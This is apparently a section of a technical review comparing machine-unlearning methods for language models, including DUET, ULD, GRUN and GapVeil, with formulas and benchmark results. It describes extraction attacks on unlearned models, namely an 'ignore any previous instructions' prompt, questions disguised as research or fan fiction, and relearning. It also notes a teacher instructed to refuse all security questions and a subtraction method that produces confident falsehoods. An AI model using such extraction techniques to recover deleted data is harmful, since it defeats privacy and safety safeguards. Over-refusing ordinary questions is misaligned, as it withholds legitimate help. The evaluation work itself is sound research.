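DUET, which Zhong and colleagues published in January 2026, uses the same model as teacher and student. The teacher is the original model, given an instruction before each question to answer as if it had never known about Harry Potter. The student gets only the question, and training changes its weights until it responds much like the teacher.

The student copies only the start of the reply. Let $x$ be a question, $c$ the instruction, and $g_T$ and $g_\theta$ the logits that teacher and student give to each possible first token. If $C_K$ is the set of $K$ tokens with the teacher's highest logits, the loss is

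$$L_{\text{DUET}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in F\cup R}\left[\sum_{i\in C_K}\ell\left(g_\theta^i(x) - g_T^i(c,x)\right)\right].$$

Here $\ell$ is the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small differences but only linearly with large ones. With the usual threshold of 1, a difference of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.08 and a difference of 6 gives a loss of 5.5, so a few extreme logits don't dominate training. Zhong and colleagues use $K = 1{,}000$. After training, the most likely first tokens for a question about the books were words such as "None" and "Unfortunately".

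DUET uses the same loss on the retain set. The instruction should make almost no difference to the teacher's output on a geography question, so the student learns to keep its original behavior. DUET therefore needs no separate retain term, but the balance between forgetting and retention still depends on the learning rate. At a third of the chosen rate, the answers still showed much of the Harry Potter knowledge. At a little over twice the chosen rate, the score on retained questions fell from 76 to 53.

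DUET needs very little training data because it uses only questions, without true answers or written refusals. For Harry Potter, Zhong and colleagues used 100 questions about the books (1,319 tokens) and 914 tokens of other questions, compared with about 1.44 million tokens in the novels. For each WMDP subject, they used 200 questions. A language model extracted the questions from the original texts, so the developer still needs those texts at the start.

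These are some of the results for Llama-3.2-3B. The first two columns give the overlap with the true answers:

| Model | Harry Potter questions | Retained questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.0 | 84.3 | 61.5 |
| Original with the instruction | 4.5 | 80.1 | 61.5 |
| DUET | 6.0 | 78.3 | 61.5 |
| FLAT | 0.6 | 58.3 | 58.9 |
| Gradient ascent on questions and answers | 0.0 | 75.8 | 36.5 |
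| SimNPO | 21.4 | 43.1 | 60.4 |
| UNDIAL | 29.1 | 73.9 | 58.1 |
| NPO with KL | 33.6 | 80.3 | 59.5 |
| Refusal training | 37.8 | 75.3 | 60.5 |

DUET has the best balance of the trained methods, but the prompted teacher does slightly better than the student. Training makes the forgetting last but doesn't make it more accurate. The results are also weaker on other models, with the Harry Potter score falling only from 31.9 to 16.7 on Qwen2.5-3B and from 50.4 to 24.6 on Mistral-7B.

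Some of the drop in such scores may not be due to forgetting. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the teacher's instruction with "Shorten your answer", the student's Harry Potter score still fell from 40.0 to 27.6, presumably because short answers share fewer words with the reference answers.

DUET cut Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP from 63.7% to 29.4% for biosecurity and from 43.7% to 26.6% for cybersecurity. RMU with a retain term cut it to 31.9% and 26.9%, respectively. DUET's MMLU score was about 60.6% in both cases, higher than the original model's 58.1%. Refusal training raised the MMLU score about as much with hardly any forgetting, so the gain probably comes from the retain data.

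The cybersecurity instruction required the teacher to refuse every question about computer security, including ordinary technical ones. This loss of utility would barely lower the average MMLU score.

### Whether the student has lost the knowledge

To test resistance to prompts, Zhong and colleagues told each model to ignore any previous instructions. The prompted teacher's Harry Potter score rose from 4.5 to 37.6, almost the original level, while DUET's rose only from 6.0 to 7.3. DUET's refusal therefore no longer depends on a prompt, which is the method's aim. But the test provides little evidence about whether the knowledge remains, since a DUET model has no earlier instruction to ignore.

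A harder test used 100 questions disguised as academic research or requests for help with fan fiction, each asked ten times. Models trained with DUET revealed the answer in 35.6% of attempts, compared with 37.5% for FLAT, 39.8% for gradient ascent and 43.9% for SimNPO. Zhong and colleagues conclude that DUET remains vulnerable. The language model that judged the answers may have counted too many as leaks, because gradient ascent had reduced the overlap with the true answers to zero in the main comparison, but DUET's lead is still small.

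DUET's loss gives a reason to expect leaks, because it trains the student to begin a refusal but doesn't directly change how the student would continue a true answer that someone else had begun. In Wang and colleagues' tests on TOFU, ordinary refusal training left the answers just as easy to extract this way. When Zhong and colleagues asked a DUET-trained model to continue passages about Harry Potter, the overlap with the true text fell from 26.5 to 7.1, so the training carried over to a new format. But this didn't test replies that someone else had begun, because the model still chose the first word of its reply, which is the word that DUET trains.

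*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* offers more direct evidence on what copying a teacher can achieve. In tests on Korean text and arithmetic, the researchers gave a student the original model's weights and trained it to copy an ideal teacher, a model that had never seen the forget set. The student matched the teacher's outputs almost perfectly, but when the researchers then trained both on the forget set, the student relearned it much faster. Another student, which started from random weights, relearned it about as slowly as the teacher.

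DUET's student also starts from the original weights, and the teacher retains knowledge of the books, so there is little reason to expect the student to do better. The evidence for this is indirect, because the language experiment used models with only 100 million parameters and did not include DUET. Zhong and colleagues themselves say that it is hard to tell whether a model has lost its knowledge or only refuses on the surface.

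The same paper proposes a compromise called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights before the copying begins:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.50 and a noise value of 0.20 give 0.212. A larger $\alpha$ destroys more of the hidden knowledge but takes more training to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computation. A DUET student could start from weights damaged in this way, but a few hundred questions would no longer be enough, because it would have to recover its general abilities too.

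### Subtracting what an assistant remembers

An earlier approach leaves the main model alone. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, proposed Unlearning from Logit Difference (ULD), which trains an assistant model to do the opposite of unlearning. The assistant learns to remember the forget set and to give every token the same probability on the retain set. During use, the system subtracts the assistant's logits $z_a$ from the main model's logits $z$:

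$$z_{\text{new}} = z - \alpha z_a.$$

Suppose the forget set is a biography of Isaac Newton, and the main model is completing a sentence about Newton's profession. It gives "physicist" a logit of 5 and "painter" a logit of 3, while the assistant gives them 4 and 0. Subtracting the assistant's logits, scaled by $\alpha = 0.75$, leaves 2 and 3. If these are the only two options, the probability of "physicist" falls from 88% to 27%. For a sentence about Aristotle, the assistant gives both words the same logit, so the subtraction doesn't change their probabilities.

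This avoids the usual collapse because both parts of the assistant's loss have a lower limit. The retain set also matters less, because the assistant only has to stay neutral outside the forget set, while ordinary fine-tuning has to protect everything the model knows using a small sample of it. Ji and colleagues built the assistant from the first 8 of the main model's 32 layers and trained only a LoRA adapter on them, which took less than a third as long as NPO.

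On TOFU's 10% split with Llama-2-7B, ULD scored 0.48 for forget quality and kept utility at its original 0.62, while NPO with an ordinary retain loss scored 0.29 and 0.53. The overlap between ULD's answers about deleted authors and the true answers was 42.6, close to the retrained reference's 39.8. For retained authors, the overlap fell from 98.2 to 85.9, a loss that the utility score does not reflect. As in Nullify's tests, the researchers chose the results with the best forget quality, here by picking the training epoch for each method.

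Much of this success depends on how the data is prepared. Ji and colleagues added paraphrases of the forget set, and they put altered versions with false facts into the retain set so that the assistant would remember only the true facts. Without these additions, forget quality fell to about $10^{-7}$ and utility to 0.53.

Subtraction can also make a model state falsehoods confidently. In a demonstration that deleted Newton's biography, the system eventually answered that Newton was a fictional character. If a living person had asked for deletion, such an answer could be worse for them than a refusal.

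### Training the gate and the edit

Ren and colleagues, who found that fine-tuned models still recognise the data they are meant to forget, designed a method that makes this recognition explicit. Gated representation unlearning (GRUN) freezes the main model and adds a small trainable gate and edit at three of its later layers. At the last token of the prompt, each pair changes the activation $h$ to

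$$h' = h + g(h)\,R^{\mathsf T}(Wh + b - Rh).$$

The gate $g$ outputs a number between 0 and 1. $R$ selects a few directions (four in the experiments), and $Wh+b$ gives the activation's target values along them. Suppose $h$ is $(3,4)$, $R$ selects only the first direction, and the target value is $-1$. The full edit is then $(-4,0)$. If the gate outputs 0.95, the activation becomes $(-0.8, 4)$. If it outputs 0.02, the activation barely changes, to $(2.92, 4)$.

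The developer can train these parts with almost any existing unlearning loss. An extra term teaches the gate to open for the forget set and close for the retain set. These are the results on TOFU's 5% split with Llama-3.1-8B, where the first four columns give the overlap with the true answers:

| Loss | Deleted authors, fine-tuning | Deleted authors, GRUN | Retained authors, fine-tuning | Retained authors, GRUN | GPU hours, fine-tuning | GPU hours, GRUN |
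|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| NPO | 0.201 | 0.020 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 3.96 | 0.19 |
| Refusal | 0.023 | 0.021 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 1.65 | 0.08 |

The gains in retention and speed are large, but the overlap for deleted authors is near zero, well below the roughly 0.4 that retraining leaves. On WMDP, GRUN with RMU's loss lowered Llama's biosecurity accuracy to 37.2%, compared with 49.4% for RMU alone at nearly the same MMLU score. On Mistral-7B, RMU alone did slightly better, with 25.6% compared with 29.3% for the combination.

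To handle successive unlearning requests, Ren and colleagues train a separate gate and edit for each one, then add their effects together, scaling them down as the number of requests grows. After six TOFU requests, this preserved clearly more utility than repeated fine-tuning. Rewording the questions with GPT-4 or quantizing the model did not bring back the unlearned answers.

GRUN did much worse in later tests. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* reports that GRUN beat GUARD-IT on the combined score for forgetting and utility only where GRUN had collapsed. On the 8B model, GRUN stayed fluent but scored at most 0.09 for forgetting, barely better than an unchanged model.

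This conflicts with Ren and colleagues' results on the same benchmark and a model of the same size. In their tests, the probability of the true answer fell to zero with gradient difference or NPO but was still 0.26 with the refusal loss, so the choice of loss may explain part of the disagreement. The collapses are easier to reconcile with those results, because Ren and colleagues measured only overlap and probability on the forget set, and a model that outputs gibberish scores well on both.

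### Using the unlearned model as a detector

In November 2026, Tiwary and colleagues proposed a system that keeps both the original and the unlearned model. It uses their audit score $G$, the average drop in log-probability that unlearning causes for the tokens of an answer. Some unlearning methods leave too small a gap to separate deleted answers from retained ones, so GapWiden trains the unlearned model further to create one:

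$$L_{\text{GapWiden}} = \mathbb{E}_F\left[\max(0,\,m-G)\right] + \mathbb{E}_R\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} s(g_t)\right].$$

Here $g_t$ is the drop for a single token, and $s$ is a smoothed absolute value, which is smallest when the two models agree. Tiwary and colleagues set the margin $m$ to 6. Once $G$ reaches 6, a typical token of a deleted answer is about 400 times less likely than before, and the first term stops lowering its probability.

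GapVeil then uses the gap to screen answers. The original model drafts a reply, and the system calculates $G$ for that draft. If $G$ is below a threshold, the user gets the draft. Otherwise the system bans the draft's content words and has the original model write another. For a question about Carmen Montenegro's genre, the original model would draft "historical fiction", to which the unlearned model assigns a very low probability. The system would reject this draft, ban both words and perhaps accept "romance" next. Without the ban, the original model would keep repeating itself. If only 2% of its drafts were acceptable, the system would need 50 attempts on average.

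Retention improves because the unlearned model never generates any text in this arrangement. On TOFU's 10% split with an 8B model, the average retention score of the eleven methods rose from 0.63 to 0.96. The forgetting score rose from 0.90 to 0.93, and the score for resistance to leakage rose from 0.75 to 0.99.

Part of the leakage that GapVeil removes is leakage that GapWiden causes. In a test with gradient ascent on a 3B model, GapWiden raised an outsider's advantage in spotting deleted data from 0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 0.5 is perfect. GapVeil brought this advantage to between 0.11 and 0.15 for every method.

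The system did worse on MUSE. On the news articles, forgetting rose from 0.58 to 0.89, but retention fell from 0.57 to 0.38. Tiwary and colleagues explain that the deleted and retained articles share names and phrases, so the detector also rejects good answers.

### What has to stay in place

The methods differ most in what a company must keep running and what it would expose if the files became public:

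| Method | What the developer trains | What runs during use | What someone with all the files could recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUET | The main model | The trained model alone | Probably much of the knowledge, through retraining or disguised questions |
| ULD | An assistant | The original model and the assistant | The original model, and an assistant trained to remember the deleted text |
| GRUN | Gates and edits at three layers | The original model with these parts attached | The original model, by leaving them out |
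| GapWiden and GapVeil | An unlearned model | The original and unlearned models together | The original model, and a way to tell which answers were deleted |

Only DUET changes the weights that a developer would publish. Storing ULD's assistant model after a privacy request is especially awkward because it is designed to reproduce the deleted data.

GRUN's edit depends on a gate that responds differently to each query, so a developer can't merge it into the original weights. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* uses a simpler adapter that a developer could merge. It inserts a matrix $U$ after a layer's feed-forward part and trains only that matrix, so removing $U$ restores the original model. But if the feed-forward part ends by multiplying a vector $z$ by a matrix $W$, then $U(Wz) = (UW)z$, and a developer could publish the product $UW$ instead of the two matrices. Users couldn't then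 undo the change by removing $U$, though reversing it by retraining might be no harder than reversing ordinary fine-tuning.

GapVeil requires the provider to run both the original and the unlearned model for every query. A person who asks for deletion gets evidence about the unlearned model, but the answers still come from a model trained on that person's data. Tiwary and colleagues assume the weights stay secret. They warn that someone who obtained either model's weights might use the gap to extract the data people had asked to delete, so they advise against using this mechanism on published models without other safeguards.
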